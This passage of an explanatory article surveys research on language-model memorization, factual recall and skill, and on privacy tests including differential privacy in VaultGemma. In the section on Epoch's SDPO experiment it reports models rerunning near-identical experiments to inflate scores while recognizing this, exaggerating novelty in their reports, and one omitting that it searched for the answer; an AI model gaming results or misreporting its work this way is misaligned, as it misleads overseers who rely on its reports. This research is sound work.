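Like counterfactual memorization, influence functions can give a low score to each of a million pages that state 3 × 7 = 21, even if the model depends on them collectively. Before searching for answers, Ruis and colleagues divided each score by the size of the document's gradient. This corrects for part of the effect, because a page the model already predicts well has a small gradient.

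This is good evidence that the two models learned procedures for simple mathematics from documents that demonstrate them. However, the influential documents mostly showed the same kind of calculation as the question, so the study does not show whether such documents also help with related kinds of calculation. Ruis and colleagues also note that a model can still retrieve an answer it has seen often enough, and that their results do not rule out brittle reasoning on other problems.

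### Problems that nobody had solved

A tester who cannot search the training data can use problems whose answers did not exist when the model was trained. Mathematics is well suited to this because a computer can check a proof that no one has written before.

The most famous case is the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about where a certain function equals zero, which bears on how often prime numbers occur. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with the company's model, Claude. Mathematicians had assumed for decades that the hypothesis was true (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). The proof is the evidence of skill, since answering "true" would have shown only that the model had learned what mathematicians believe.

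Alpöge released the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check step by step. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. The communities confirmed that the code compiled and that several independent checking programs accepted it. They also compared the theorem it proved with a statement of the hypothesis that experts had already vetted, because a valid proof of a subtly different statement would not prove the hypothesis. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes a separate check of all 175,187 files, which found no errors and no unproved assumptions beyond Lean's three standard axioms. Rubinstein also confirmed a version that Anthropic staff and Claude had cut to about 76,000 lines.

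Claude is unlikely to have taken its proof, which passed every check, from the long draft proof that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Masullo had shared his draft with other mathematicians months before Alpöge's announcement. But Torres (2026) writes in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that the draft became public only on the day of the announcement, and that readers using AI models reported problems in it within hours.

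It is harder to tell how much of the skill was Claude's. According to Torres's summary of a *Quanta Magazine* report, Alpöge worked with Claude for months, repeatedly guiding it with expert knowledge, so the proof does not show that Claude would have found the same route alone. An OpenAI release in October 2026 is better evidence of a model's own skill, although its problems were less famous. It contained more than 370 results, most of which OpenAI's model had produced from a single prompt.

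New proofs also depend heavily on recall. Rubinstein lists published results that the Lean proof uses, and the number theorist Filippo Nuccio told *Quanta* that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. Much of that material was presumably in Claude's training data. Remembering a theorem is factual recall, but choosing the right theorems and combining them into a new proof takes skill.

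Success in mathematics is not good evidence of skill in other areas. Williams raises the possibility that models could solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. Mathematics also provides unusually clear feedback, because a checking program either accepts or rejects a proof. Someone repairing a clock with a model's advice has to take the clock apart to find out whether the advice was right.

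### Reinventing a training method

A tester can also hide a known answer from a model by choosing a discovery made after its training data ends. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes such an experiment by the research group Epoch AI. The hidden discovery was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a training method in which a language model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Epoch asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5, which had not seen the SDPO paper, to invent a method that improved on a strong existing one. Each model had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access.

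Neither Sol's method nor Fable 5's came close to matching SDPO. Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement on a generous assessment, and 15% after Epoch allowed for how much the method slowed training. That gain seemed to come from copying earlier methods that Sol had access to. Fable 5's method brought no real improvement.

The models' own reports would have given a different impression, and both exaggerated how new their methods were. Both models had repeatedly run nearly identical experiments so that chance would eventually produce a better score. Owen and Bye found from the models' written reasoning that both models had recognized this would inflate their results. A tester who looks only at the final score could therefore mistake luck for skill, even when the model has no answer to remember.

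By the time Epoch finished its report, newer models were available whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra scored highest, with a method based on a partial reconstruction of SDPO. Astra did not mention SDPO in its own report, but it had searched the code it was given for that name. Owen and Bye conclude that memorization accounted for most of its score. Someone who didn't know about the paper could have taken the score as evidence that Astra can invent training methods.

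The comparison does not isolate the effect of memory, because Astra is also a newer model than Sol and may be better at research in general. Knowing about the method was also not enough to succeed. Fable 5.1 also showed signs of remembering the paper and tried to implement SDPO, but gave up after several experiments went badly. Fable 5 did not match the original result even when Epoch gave it the text of the paper. These results illustrate Hartmann and colleagues' distinction between knowing a description of an algorithm and being able to carry it out.

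One discovery is a small sample, and inventing a method that matches a successful paper is much harder than applying a familiar procedure to new numbers. Fable did better in a contest to train an image classifier as quickly as possible, described in the LessWrong post *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*. It added new ideas to a leading earlier solution, while Opus 4.8 and GPT 5.5 started from an older one and mostly shortened the training run. The testers ran each solution 200 times, so a lucky run is unlikely to explain the difference. But the contest had no hidden answer dated after Fable's training, and some of the ideas that were new to the contest may have been in papers Fable had already seen.

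## Do the four kinds of learning rise and fall together?

A large language model usually reproduces more of its training text verbatim, recalls more facts and solves more problems than a small one. If the four kinds of learning always rose and fell together, a developer could run one test and infer the results of the others. To find out whether they do, researchers have to measure several kinds in the same models while changing one thing, such as the training data or the weights.

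### Planting documents in the training data

*Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) trained eight models in matched pairs. One model in each pair trained on ordinary web text, and the other on nearly the same text with extra documents inserted: passages from books and Wikipedia, biographies, chat logs, and questions from standard tests with their answers. The models had 1 or 8 billion weights and trained on 100 or 500 billion tokens. The researchers randomly chose how often to insert each document, from 0 to 256 times, and removed matching documents from the web text. The insertions made up 0.08% of the smaller training set and 0.016% of the larger one.

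This design avoids the problem of Corrigan's 99 near-copies, because a document's copies are either all in the training data or all absent from it. Documents that were never inserted serve as matched controls.

A document can affect a model's predictions without becoming extractable. In the 8-billion-weight model trained on 100 billion tokens, inserting a Wikipedia passage four times measurably lowered the model's loss on it, but exact copying became more common only at 16 insertions.

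The invented biographies listed details such as a person's birthplace, university and email address. After 16 insertions, the same model supplied a missing detail almost every time when the prompt contained the rest of the biography, but did much worse when the prompt gave only the person's name. The models could often produce an email address from the name alone, but not a random identification code, though they could complete the code when the prompt included the rest of the biography.

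Wei and colleagues also trained models on paraphrased biographies instead of identical copies. When the prompt included the rest of the original biography, the larger model's accuracy at choosing the missing detail from a list fell from 100% to 89%. When the prompt gave only the name, the model trained on paraphrases did better than the one trained on heavily repeated copies. Paraphrasing thus made the model worse at filling gaps in a familiar text but better at recalling facts without it. The benefit depended on the model's size and the form of the test, and the 1-billion-weight model trained on paraphrases could not produce the details itself. FictionalQA gave weaker evidence that varied wording helps.

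The models memorized the conversations in the chat logs, but they did little better than chance at inferring which of ten descriptions of a user's interests and habits matched a username. The more strongly they had memorized a conversation, the lower the probability they gave the correct description. They were better at choosing the right username for a description, doing so up to 34% of the time after 64 insertions, compared with 10% for guessing.

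The contrast between memory and skill was clearest on test questions. On three of the tests, inserting questions into the training data once was enough to raise accuracy on them. On other questions from the same tests, the models mostly did no better than models trained on no questions from those tests. WinoGrande, a test of what a pronoun refers to, has pairs of questions with opposite answers. In "The clock did not fit in the box because it was too large", "it" is the clock, but if "large" becomes "small", "it" is the box. Models trained on one question of a pair did worse on the other than on questions from pairs they had never seen, apparently because they repeated the answer they had learned.

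### Teaching a skill in a shared training run

A few thousand test questions may be too few to teach a skill. Bordt and Pawelczyk replaced 0.09% of a model's training data, about 180 million tokens, with artificial school mathematics problems. The model became much better at new problems of this kind. It also became slightly better at problems that needed more steps than any it had trained on, which memorized answers would not explain.

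This was one of ten experiments that Bordt and Pawelczyk conducted in a single training run to avoid training a separate model for each. The data for all ten made up 1.8% of the training tokens. In another experiment, they added texts about invented people and things. Every 1,000 training steps, a program checked how well the model knew the facts in these texts and adjusted how often they would appear. By the end, the model answered 25% of the questions about these facts correctly.

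Experiments can share a training run only if none of them changes the results of another. To check this, Bordt and Pawelczyk briefly trained a partly trained model on the data for one experiment, then measured the outcomes of the others. They repeated this for each experiment and found no significant effects between them. The check could detect such effects, because training on the answers to an easy science test raised scores on a harder one by 6.2 points. Wei and colleagues similarly trained three smaller models, each with only one group of inserted documents, and got matching results.

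If knowing more facts directly improved mathematical skill, or vice versa, this check might have revealed it. But it is weak evidence that the kinds of learning are independent in general, because it covered only brief training on small amounts of data and was unsuitable for the experiment on verbatim memorization. Model size is another reason to distinguish facts from skill, since a model with only 179 million weights could answer some of the factual questions, but the mathematical skill appeared only in models with at least 546 million.

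### More training data and earlier exposure

Wei and colleagues found that models trained on 500 billion tokens memorized the inserted documents less than models trained on 100 billion, although both had seen each document equally often. Yet the models trained on more data were more capable. When trained without the inserted documents, the 8-billion-weight model scored 66% on WinoGrande after 100 billion tokens and 72% after 500 billion. Its score on MMLU, a test of knowledge and problem-solving in 57 subjects, rose from 28%, barely above chance, to 54%.

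The models with more weights memorized documents after fewer insertions and also scored higher on general tests. Memory and skill therefore appear to rise together when only model size varies, but they can appear to move in opposite directions when only the size of the training set varies.

The timing of the insertions also mattered. Wei and colleagues trained further models with 1 billion weights and inserted the documents during only part of training. The finished model did not retain documents inserted only in the first quarter, but it retained more when the insertions were confined to the last quarter than when they were spread throughout. In copies saved during training, memorization grew while the documents kept appearing and faded once they stopped. Wei and colleagues therefore recommend placing sensitive documents early and diluting them with more data, although a developer who can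 identify such documents could also filter them out.

### What happens when the weights are full

Dilution makes sense if a model has limited room for individual documents. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, tried to measure that room. They divide what a model retains about a text into generalization, which is information about how such texts are produced, and unintended memorization, which is information about this text in particular. They estimate the second part in bits:

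unintended memorization = log₂ [max(P_model, P_reference) / P_reference]

*P*_model is the probability that the model being tested gives the text, and *P*_reference is the probability from a reference model that stands in for general knowledge. If the reference model gives "marmalade" a probability of 1/1,024 after Corrigan's words and the model being tested gives it 1/2, the second probability is 512 times the first. Since 512 is 2⁹, the model has memorized 9 bits. If both models can calculate 2¹⁰⁰, a training text that states the answer adds nothing to the score.

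Morris and colleagues measured the most a model could store by training small models on random tokens, which contain no pattern to generalize from. They drew each token from 2,048 possibilities, so each carried 11 bits and a sequence of 64 tokens carried 704. As they added sequences, the amount a model memorized rose, then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. A model with 6.86 million weights held about 25 million bits, equivalent to nearly 36,000 sequences. Storing each weight with 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight.

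These models had at most about 20 million weights. If the figure also held for a Llama model with 8 billion weights, that model could store about 3.6 gigabytes. Its training text took up around 7 terabytes, so it would have to discard most of the detail.

Morris and colleagues then trained models on ordinary web text after removing duplicates. With small training sets, the models memorized individual texts. The models' predictions of new text got worse as the training set approached their capacity, then improved rapidly once it exceeded that capacity, a pattern called double descent. As the predictions improved, unintended memorization per text fell. Morris and colleagues suggest that a model without room to store each text separately has to find features that many texts share.

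On the largest training sets, the models completed training texts almost exactly as often as unseen ones, so general prediction could account for all the successful extraction. This result doesn't carry over directly to released models, whose training data contains many duplicates. In Cooper and colleagues' test with 50-token suffixes, OLMo 2 32B reproduced training passages almost 20 times as often as unseen ones. A text could also leave a trace in a model without being extractable. In some of Morris and colleagues' experiments, a simple test based on the loss reliably distinguished training texts from new ones, with a score of 0.97 out of 1, although the extraction rate was zero.

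Counting bits does not distinguish a memorized sentence from a memorized fact. If a model knows that Corrigan works in Port Ansley and the reference model does not, the town counts as unintended memorization however the model learned it. The smaller model's score may also be too low for web text, because the reference model was trained on a larger dataset that included the smaller model's training texts and may have memorized some of them.

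### Removing the weights that recitation uses

In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) edited a trained model, OLMo 2 7B, rather than changing the training data. They looked for parts of its weights that matter for reciting particular texts but matter little for predicting text in general.

A layer of the model multiplies the numbers that enter it by a table of weights. Merullo and colleagues split each table into many components, each of which detects one pattern in the incoming numbers and adds one pattern to the outgoing ones. They ran about 20 million tokens through the model and estimated the curvature of each component, meaning how sharply the average loss bends when that component changes:

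curvature ≈ λ × μ

Here μ is the average squared strength of the component's input pattern, and λ is the average squared gradient of the loss along its output pattern. A component scores high if its input pattern is common and its output strongly affects predictions.

The method depends on averaging curvature over many texts. If a component used by every text has a curvature of 1 for each of them, its average is 1. A component that helps to recite one text in 10,000 might have a curvature of 100 for that text and zero for the others, for an average of 0.01. Recitation can therefore depend heavily on components that look unimportant when curvature is averaged over the whole dataset.

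Merullo and colleagues ranked the components by curvature, kept the top ones that together made up 60% of the total, and deleted the rest. They did this to two weight tables in each of three layers. These are some of the results.

| Test | Before | After | Share of score kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reciting memorized web passages | 99.9% | 3.4% | 3% |
| Finishing famous quotations | 99.9% | 16.1% | 16% |
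| School mathematics problems | 67.5% | 44.7% | 66% |
| Trivia, closed-book | 78.0% | 64.8% | 83% |
| Trivia with a Wikipedia page supplied | 76.0% | 72.0% | 95% |
| Logical expressions using "and", "or" and "not" | 76.4% | 81.2% | 106% |

On the main tests, the edited model kept 74–86% of its score on closed-book facts, 66–74% on mathematics, 93–99% on open-book facts and 95–106% on logic. The difference between closed-book and open-book questions suggests that the edit damaged the model's access to stored facts more than its ability to understand a question and find the answer in a text.

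The damage to recitation looks larger because the test requires every token to be right. If each of 48 tokens had a 93% chance of surviving the edit, only about 3% of passages would survive whole. But the edit caused more than occasional slips. Only 8.8% of the outputs were at least three-quarters correct. Some memory remained, since the average exact match rose from 6.6 to 13.3 tokens when the researchers changed the position of the prompts. They don't claim to have erased the memories completely, and they expect further training could bring some back.

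The results for mathematics show that skills need not move together either. In a problem about three flocks of sheep, the edited model wrote the same steps as the original but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Its score on university-level mathematics questions fell from 23.4% to 15.8%, while its score on computer science questions stayed at about 26%. Merullo and colleagues could not tell whether the model had memorized individual sums or had used a precise procedure that relies on rarely used components. The second explanation is plausible because Ruis and colleagues found evidence that other models learned arithmetic as a procedure.

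Accuracy fell most on rare facts. It dropped by 78% relative to the original model for the chief executives of companies, but hardly changed for the largest cities of countries. Merullo and colleagues ordered these kinds of fact partly by whether models tend to store them in a linear form, in which a simple formula can turn the model's internal state for a name into the answer.

That form may also affect whether a model can use a fact to reach new conclusions. If a training text says that Mary grew up in France and writes books in French, a model should assume that she is a native speaker even if no text says so. *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) calls facts that support such conclusions active and other known facts inert. In tests of eleven open models on 70 kinds of relation, the more linear a relation was before fine-tuning, the better new knowledge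 built on it generalized. A model that answers a factual question correctly may therefore still fail to draw the obvious conclusion from that fact.

The edit also raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, from 19.0 to 22.8. Another method, which learns from examples of memorized text which weights to switch off, reduced recitation of the web passages to 6.0% and left the closed-book trivia score almost unchanged at 76.6%. But that model still finished 60% of the quotations, and its score on another set of factual questions fell sharply.

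### Why rare cases may require memorization

The larger losses on rare facts fit an argument in Feldman's *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019) about classifiers, programs that sort things into categories. Many datasets have a long tail, meaning many kinds of case that are each rare. Suppose a program learns to diagnose clocks from 50,000 examples, and only one of those clocks is driven by hanging iron cones. Such a clock may never come up again, or it may turn up once in every 50,000 repairs, and the program can't tell which from one example. If it ignores all such examples, it will fail on the rare kinds that do return, which together may be common.

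Feldman's measure of memorization resembles counterfactual memorization, but uses the probability that a program gives an example its training label. Feldman proves that the expected error obeys

error ≥ lowest possible error + τ₁ × *m*

where *m* is the expected number of one-off training examples that the program gets wrong, and τ₁ is the average frequency of the kinds that appeared exactly once. Feldman's illustration has 50,000 kinds, with the second half as common as the first, the third a third as common, and so on. In a sample of 50,000 examples, about 17% are one-offs, and τ₁ is about 0.47/50,000. Getting every one-off wrong would add about 8 percentage points of error (0.17 × 0.47). With ten categories, a guess would be right a tenth of the time, which leaves a cost of about 7 points.

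The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) describes the same dependence for groups, where removing a rare group from the training data lowers accuracy on the test cases that depend on it but not on unrelated ones. So dependence on individual examples and accuracy on new cases can rise together, at least in the long tail.

Feldman's result is about remembering the right answer for a rare kind of case, which does not require remembering the wording. A model could learn from Corrigan's page that thickened oil can stop a clock and forget the detail about marmalade. *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* (2020) extends the argument to irrelevant details and shows that some tasks require a learner to retain them. Those tasks are specially constructed mathematical problems, so although memorizing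 irrelevant details can be unavoidable, the result does not show that a language model needs to recite web pages to perform well.

### Recitation draws on general ability

In *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Huang, Yang and Potts (2024) argue that recitation and general ability are hard to separate because a model uses its general ability to recite. They continued training Pythia models from several stages of pretraining, inserting new passages at controlled intervals. Models from later stages, which predict text better, memorized longer stretches after the same number of exposures. Models also usually memorized normal passages better than versions with their tokens shuffled. If a model stored strings under a distinctive label, the shuffled versions should have been at least as easy to memorize.

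A model that can already predict most of a sentence has less to store. After one exposure, the largest model tested could recite about 12 tokens of a normal passage but only 5 of a scrambled one. With larger training batches, like those in ordinary pretraining, it could recite less of a normal passage.

Huang and colleagues then had a model recite a passage while they replaced its internal state at one token of the prompt with the state from unrelated text. If the prompt had triggered the whole recitation, every later token should have depended on it. Only some did, and the share fell as the recitation went on. They conclude that ordinary prediction supplies the rest. But some later tokens may instead have depended on the memorized words just before them, which the researchers had left in place.

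They also found that methods for removing memorized passages often left the passages recoverable and made the model worse. Wei and colleagues tried three methods of removing half of their most frequently inserted documents, and all three also damaged the model's memory of the other half. However, general familiarity did not always help recitation in their experiments. They had expected passages from popular books to be easier to memorize, because the web discusses those books more, but found little difference.

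A model may need general ability to recite efficiently, without needing its store of memorized passages to reason. That would reconcile Huang and colleagues' finding that better models memorize more with Merullo and colleagues' finding that deleting the components behind recitation left logic almost intact. The rise in perplexity after the deletion suggests that the separation between recitation and general ability is incomplete.

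### Comparing the interventions

Even two tests of recitation can give opposite results for the same change in training. *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (von Arx and Dieudonné, 2026) compared models trained to fill gaps in texts with models trained only to continue them. Given the start of a passage, the gap-filling models more often recovered short or partial matches, while the others more often gave high probabilities to long exact continuations.

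In the table below, dependence means the effect of including a document and all its copies, and an empty cell means the experiment did not measure that kind of learning. Only changes to model size and training set size have results in all four columns, and they affect skill and memory differently.

| Change | Verbatim memorization | Dependence on one document | Factual recall | Skill | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
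| More weights | Rises | Rises | Rises | Rises on general tests | Wei and colleagues |
| Five times more training text | Falls | Falls | Falls for inserted facts | Rises on general tests | Wei and colleagues |
| Inserting documents only in the first quarter of training | Falls | Falls | Falls | | Wei and colleagues |
| Paraphrases instead of identical copies | | | Rises in the larger model when the prompt gives only a name | | Wei and colleagues |
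| Inserting test questions with answers | | Rises, sometimes after one insertion | | Mostly no gain on new questions | Wei and colleagues |
| Adding mathematics problems | | | No detectable change | Rises | Bordt and Pawelczyk |
| More text than the weights can hold | Falls to the rate for unseen text | Falls | | | Morris and colleagues |
| Deleting low-curvature components | Falls from 99.9% to 3.4% | | Keeps 74–86% of score | Keeps 66–74% in mathematics, 95–106% in logic | Merullo and colleagues |
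| Starting from a later stage of pretraining | Rises | | | | Huang and colleagues |
| Training to fill gaps | More short matches, fewer confident long ones | | | | von Arx and Dieudonné |

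## What does a low memorization rate show about privacy?

Developers often report a rate of verbatim memorization to show how well a new model protects the people in its training data. This is only one of the four kinds of learning, and the others can change when it doesn't. Ilse Corrigan would want to know whether a stranger could use the model to get her phone number, and she could learn only part of the answer from a low rate.

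### What developers report

Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a typical version of the prefix and suffix test, with 50 tokens in each part and passages sampled from across the training data. The developers counted a passage as exactly memorized if the model's continuation matched every token of the suffix, and as approximately memorized if it was within a 10% edit distance. By this measure, the Gemma 3 models memorized much less than earlier Gemma and Gemini models. The developers then searched the memorized outputs for personal information, using a program designed to flag too much rather than too little, and found none. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports the same two results for Google's Gemini 2 models.

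Developers also try to keep personal details out of the training data. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes filters that remove certain personal information and reduce the risk of recitation.

*Apertus* (2025) reports a harder test of the Apertus models, an open family with up to 70 billion weights, using texts that the models had seen up to 128 times in training. The models' continuations overlapped with these texts no more than with unrelated books. The paper attributes this to Goldfish Loss, a technique that leaves some tokens out of the loss so that the model isn't trained to predict them. This interrupts long recitations, but it may not stop the model from reproducing a phone number, which is only a few tokens long.

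Finding no personal information among the memorized outputs can be weak evidence that a model has memorized none. Suppose a developer tests a million passages and the model has memorized 0.01% of them (an invented rate), or 100 passages. Even if 3% of all memorized passages contained personal information, a sample of 100 would have about a 5% chance of including none. The largest Gemma 3 model was trained on 14 trillion tokens, equivalent to 140 billion passages of 100 tokens. At these rates, it would have memorized about 14 million passages, 420,000 of them with personal information.

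### An average over very different pages

Lemley and Cooper note that published estimates of memorization range from 0.1% to 10% of training sequences, and that each is an average for a specific procedure, model and dataset. An average can hide large differences between texts, as *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) shows. In its experiment, Comma, an open model, continued the openings of 1,000 training passages about ten times each. It reproduced the passage's next 50 tokens in 2.15% of its attempts.

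| Times the passage appeared in the training data | Passages tested | Attempts that reproduced it |
|---|---|---|
| Once | 938 | 0.9% |
| 2–9 | 36 | 1.1% |
| 10 or more | 26 | 48.5% |

The 26 most repeated passages made up 2.6% of the test but accounted for about 59% of the successful attempts. Their 48.5% success rate is imprecise because there were so few of them. Still, if 99 websites had copied Corrigan's page word for word, she could learn almost nothing about her own risk from the average success rate of 2.15%.

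Privacy risk can vary between people, just as memorization varies between passages. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues cite an audit of medical imaging models in which Knolle and colleagues (2026) tried to infer which patients' scans were in the training data. Knolle and colleagues did barely better than chance overall, but could identify some patients almost perfectly. Those patients came disproportionately from under-represented groups.

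### Near-copies

*Preventing Generation of Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) describes a filter built to stop models from copying their training data exactly. Before a model added a token, a program checked whether that token would complete a run of tokens recorded from the training data. If so, the model had to choose another. The models still produced memorized text, but with a changed space, a spelling mistake or "&" in place of "and". Ippolito and colleagues also got GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, to reproduce public code in a slightly different style, despite its optional filter against copying such code.

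They also measured memorization without any filter. Including near-copies raised the measured rate, at most doubling it. They caution that their threshold for a near-copy could be too loose or too strict, and that a human reader might not recognize every match as a copy.

Google DeepMind now counts near-copies in its own tests. For Gemma 3, approximate matches were about 24 times as common as exact ones, so a test for exact matches alone would have missed about 96% of the matches. The two studies define a near-copy differently, so their figures are not directly comparable.

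Even a memorization rate that counts near-copies may not show whether a model reveals Corrigan's phone number. Gemma 3 splits numbers into single digits, so "555-0142" takes about eight tokens. A 50-token continuation can contain five wrong tokens and still count as approximately memorized, so a model could get the last four digits wrong and still add to the rate. It could also give the right number in a completely reworded sentence without adding to the rate.

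Tests of whether a particular text was in the training data have a similar problem. They may class a reworded passage as unseen even when it discloses the same information, according to a brief by the think tank ICLE.

### A phone number without its sentence

A tester has to ask a model for a phone number to find out whether the model can reveal it. Training on paraphrased biographies made Wei and colleagues' larger model worse at completing the original text but better at recalling details when given a person's name, so a developer who reduces recitation this way could make it easier to look someone up.

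Ustaomeroglu and colleagues tested factual recall directly with medical records. They took published case reports, attached an invented identifier to each, and fine-tuned models to diagnose the patient from the report. Then they gave the models only the identifier and asked for the diagnosis. A model could answer reliably only if it had memorized which patient had which disease, and it could answer without reciting any of the report.

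They also used their two-model score to reduce this kind of memorization during fine-tuning. While training one model on its half of the data, they penalized it whenever it gave a token a much higher probability than the model trained on the other half did, so nobody had to mark which tokens were sensitive. Memorization fell nearly to the level of a model that had not trained on the records, with little loss of usefulness. But duplicates weaken the penalty as they weaken the score, so it would not protect Corrigan's number if both halves contained it.

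### Working out what nobody wrote down

A model can also reveal facts about a person that aren't in its training data. Suppose an anonymous forum user writes that the morning ferry made her late, that she spent the week repairing the clock above the fish market, and that she always closes her shop for the regatta. A capable model might infer that she repairs clocks in Port Ansley. The clues are in the prompt, so this is an open-book task, and solving it takes skill.

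Staab, Vero and colleagues tested this ability in *Beyond Memorization* (2023) by giving language models comments by real Reddit users and asking for attributes such as the users' location, income and sex. The best model, GPT-4, was right about 85% of the time, and current models are far more capable. Deleting the users' comments from the training data would not prevent such inferences, because whoever asks the question supplies the comments.

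*Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!* (Mireshghallah and Li, 2025) describes inference as one of five kinds of privacy incident. The other four are a model repeating its training data, a provider exposing users' conversations, an AI agent passing on private data it has access to, and a model with web search gathering scattered details about one person. In one example, ChatGPT's research tool found the name of someone's pet cat, the kind of detail people use to recover passwords, in the code of a web page. The model could do this without having memorized the page.

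They also classified 1,322 papers on AI and privacy from leading conferences between 2016 and 2025. About 92% dealt with memorized training data or with protecting users' conversations, and less than 8% with the other three kinds of incident. They argue that the most pressing harms have causes other than memorization. The count is good evidence that researchers have neglected those harms, but it does not measure how often each harm occurs.

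### What later training can bring back

Developers usually measure memorization before release, but anyone who downloads an open model can continue to train it. In October 2026, Li, Chen and colleagues showed in *Sleeping Secrets* that such training can make a model reveal personal details it had become less likely to give. They used small open models that had learned to match real people to their email addresses from the published emails of the energy company Enron. Further training on Wikipedia text made the models worse at recalling the addresses. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on examples the models had generated, without supplying any real addresses.

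Across six models, this fine-tuning recovered between 6 and 21 more addresses out of 100. GPT-2 Medium, the clearest case, went from 42 to 63. To check whether the fine-tuning had just taught the model to guess addresses, Li and colleagues applied the same weight changes to a matching model that had never seen the pairs. That model could guess some addresses because they follow patterns based on people's names, but it got 13 right both before and after the changes.

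The method worked much less well when the answers were random codes with no pattern to exploit, so it would threaten Corrigan's email address more than her phone number. It also recovered almost no addresses when the developer had trained the model to suppress them. The largest model tested had only 4 billion weights, and all the main results come from one set of emails. But the study shows that a low recall rate at release does not guarantee a low rate later.

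### A guarantee about training

A test shows only what one set of prompts brought out. Differential privacy is instead a mathematical guarantee about the training procedure, and it holds whatever anyone later asks the model. It limits how much any single unit of data can change the probability of any result:

P(result with the unit) ≤ e^ε × P(result without the unit) + δ

The result could be anything the model might produce, such as giving "0142" as the end of Corrigan's number. The probabilities account for randomness in both training and sampling an answer. A smaller ε means stronger protection, and δ is a small allowance for cases where the limit set by ε fails. The guarantee still holds after later fine-tuning, as long as the new data does not include the protected information.

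The most important choice is the unit that the privacy guarantee protects, which might be a sentence, a document or everything one person has written. The guarantee is much weaker for information spread over several units.

Google's *VaultGemma* (2025) describes a model with 1 billion weights, trained from scratch with differential privacy. The privacy guarantee applies to each sequence of 1,024 tokens, or about 750 words, with an ε of at most 2 and a δ of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. Google joined short documents to fill a sequence and split long ones across several.

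At each step, the training program drew a random batch of about 518,000 sequences. For each one, it calculated the gradient, the change in the weights that would best improve the model's prediction of that sequence. It shrank any gradient larger than a fixed size, so that no sequence could have an unusually large effect. It then combined the gradients and added random noise before changing the weights. The noise can hide the effect of one sequence, but the model can still learn a pattern that recurs in thousands of them.

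### What the guarantee allows

Suppose Corrigan's number appears in one training sequence, and that a model trained without it would guess the last four digits correctly one time in 10,000. Since e² is about 7.39, the guarantee limits the chance for a model trained with the sequence to about 7.39 × 0.0001, or one in 1,350. The δ term is too small to matter here.

If the number appears in *n* sequences, the guarantee applies once for each, and the limits multiply:

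P(with all n) ≤ e^(nε) × P(with none) + δ × (e^(nε) − 1) / (e^ε − 1)

| Sequences containing the number | Limit on the chance of giving the last four digits |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.074% |
| 2 | 0.55% |
| 4 | 30% |
| 5 | None |
| 10 | None |

For ten sequences, the factor is e²⁰, or about 485 million, and the formula gives a limit of about 48,500 on the probability. A probability can't exceed 1, so the guarantee allows the model to give the number every time. This doesn't mean the model will, and a more detailed analysis of the training might give a tighter limit.

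Long passages get more protection, because a model that had never seen one would have almost no chance of producing it. But the δ term grows too, and with 13 sequences it exceeds 1 by itself, so from there this calculation gives no limit for any text, however unlikely.

Sinha and McKenna (2025) similarly write in *VaultGemma*, the model's announcement, that if a fact occurs in only one sequence, VaultGemma "essentially does not know that fact", but that it can generally provide information that many sequences contain. The first claim is accurate for a phone number but less so for something easier to guess. If a model trained without Corrigan's page had a 10% chance of naming Port Ansley, the guarantee would allow a model trained with the page a chance of up to 74%.

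A page can also appear in several sequences without anyone copying it. Google sampled documents from some sources up to seven times, though fewer than three times for most sources. It counts each repeat as a separate unit, so if Corrigan's page were sampled seven times, the guarantee would not limit the chance of the model revealing the last four digits of her number, even if no other website mentioned the number.

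Sinha and McKenna say that a guarantee for each user would be better where it is clear which data belongs to which user. Such a guarantee would cover all the pages Corrigan wrote, but not the 99 directory entries that other people wrote about her.

Memorization can be a privacy problem even when the information in a sequence is already public. Corrigan advertises her number, so it is reasonable to discount the concern in her case. But the people on a stolen customer list never agreed to publish anything, even if dozens of websites have reposted the list.

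### Testing VaultGemma

Google tested VaultGemma on about a million training samples, using the same method as for Gemma 3, and found no exact or approximate memorization. Every earlier Gemma model in the comparison had a detectable memorization rate.

In *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, Diwan, Wang and Alabi wrote that most of those samples probably appeared only once in the training data, which makes memorization least likely. They tested the model on about 14,500 passages that each appear at least five times in the Pile, a public collection of text.

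| Model | Next 50 tokens exactly right | Within a 10% edit distance |
|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma, 1 billion weights | 7.6% | 12.7% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion weights | 10.7% | 18.2% |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion weights | 10.9% | 17.1% |

With five attempts per passage, VaultGemma's exact rate rose to 9.8%.

Diwan and colleagues could not check whether VaultGemma's training data included these passages and ran no matched controls, so some of the completions may have been predictions. Cooper and colleagues note that earlier studies used such controls only as an informal check, if at all. However, one of VaultGemma's completions was the second half of a hash, a string of characters whose second half a model cannot work out from the first. In a separate test, Diwan and colleagues gave VaultGemma 200 general prompts for contact details. Two of the outputs matched real people, but the researchers do not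 treat this as calibrated evidence of memorization.

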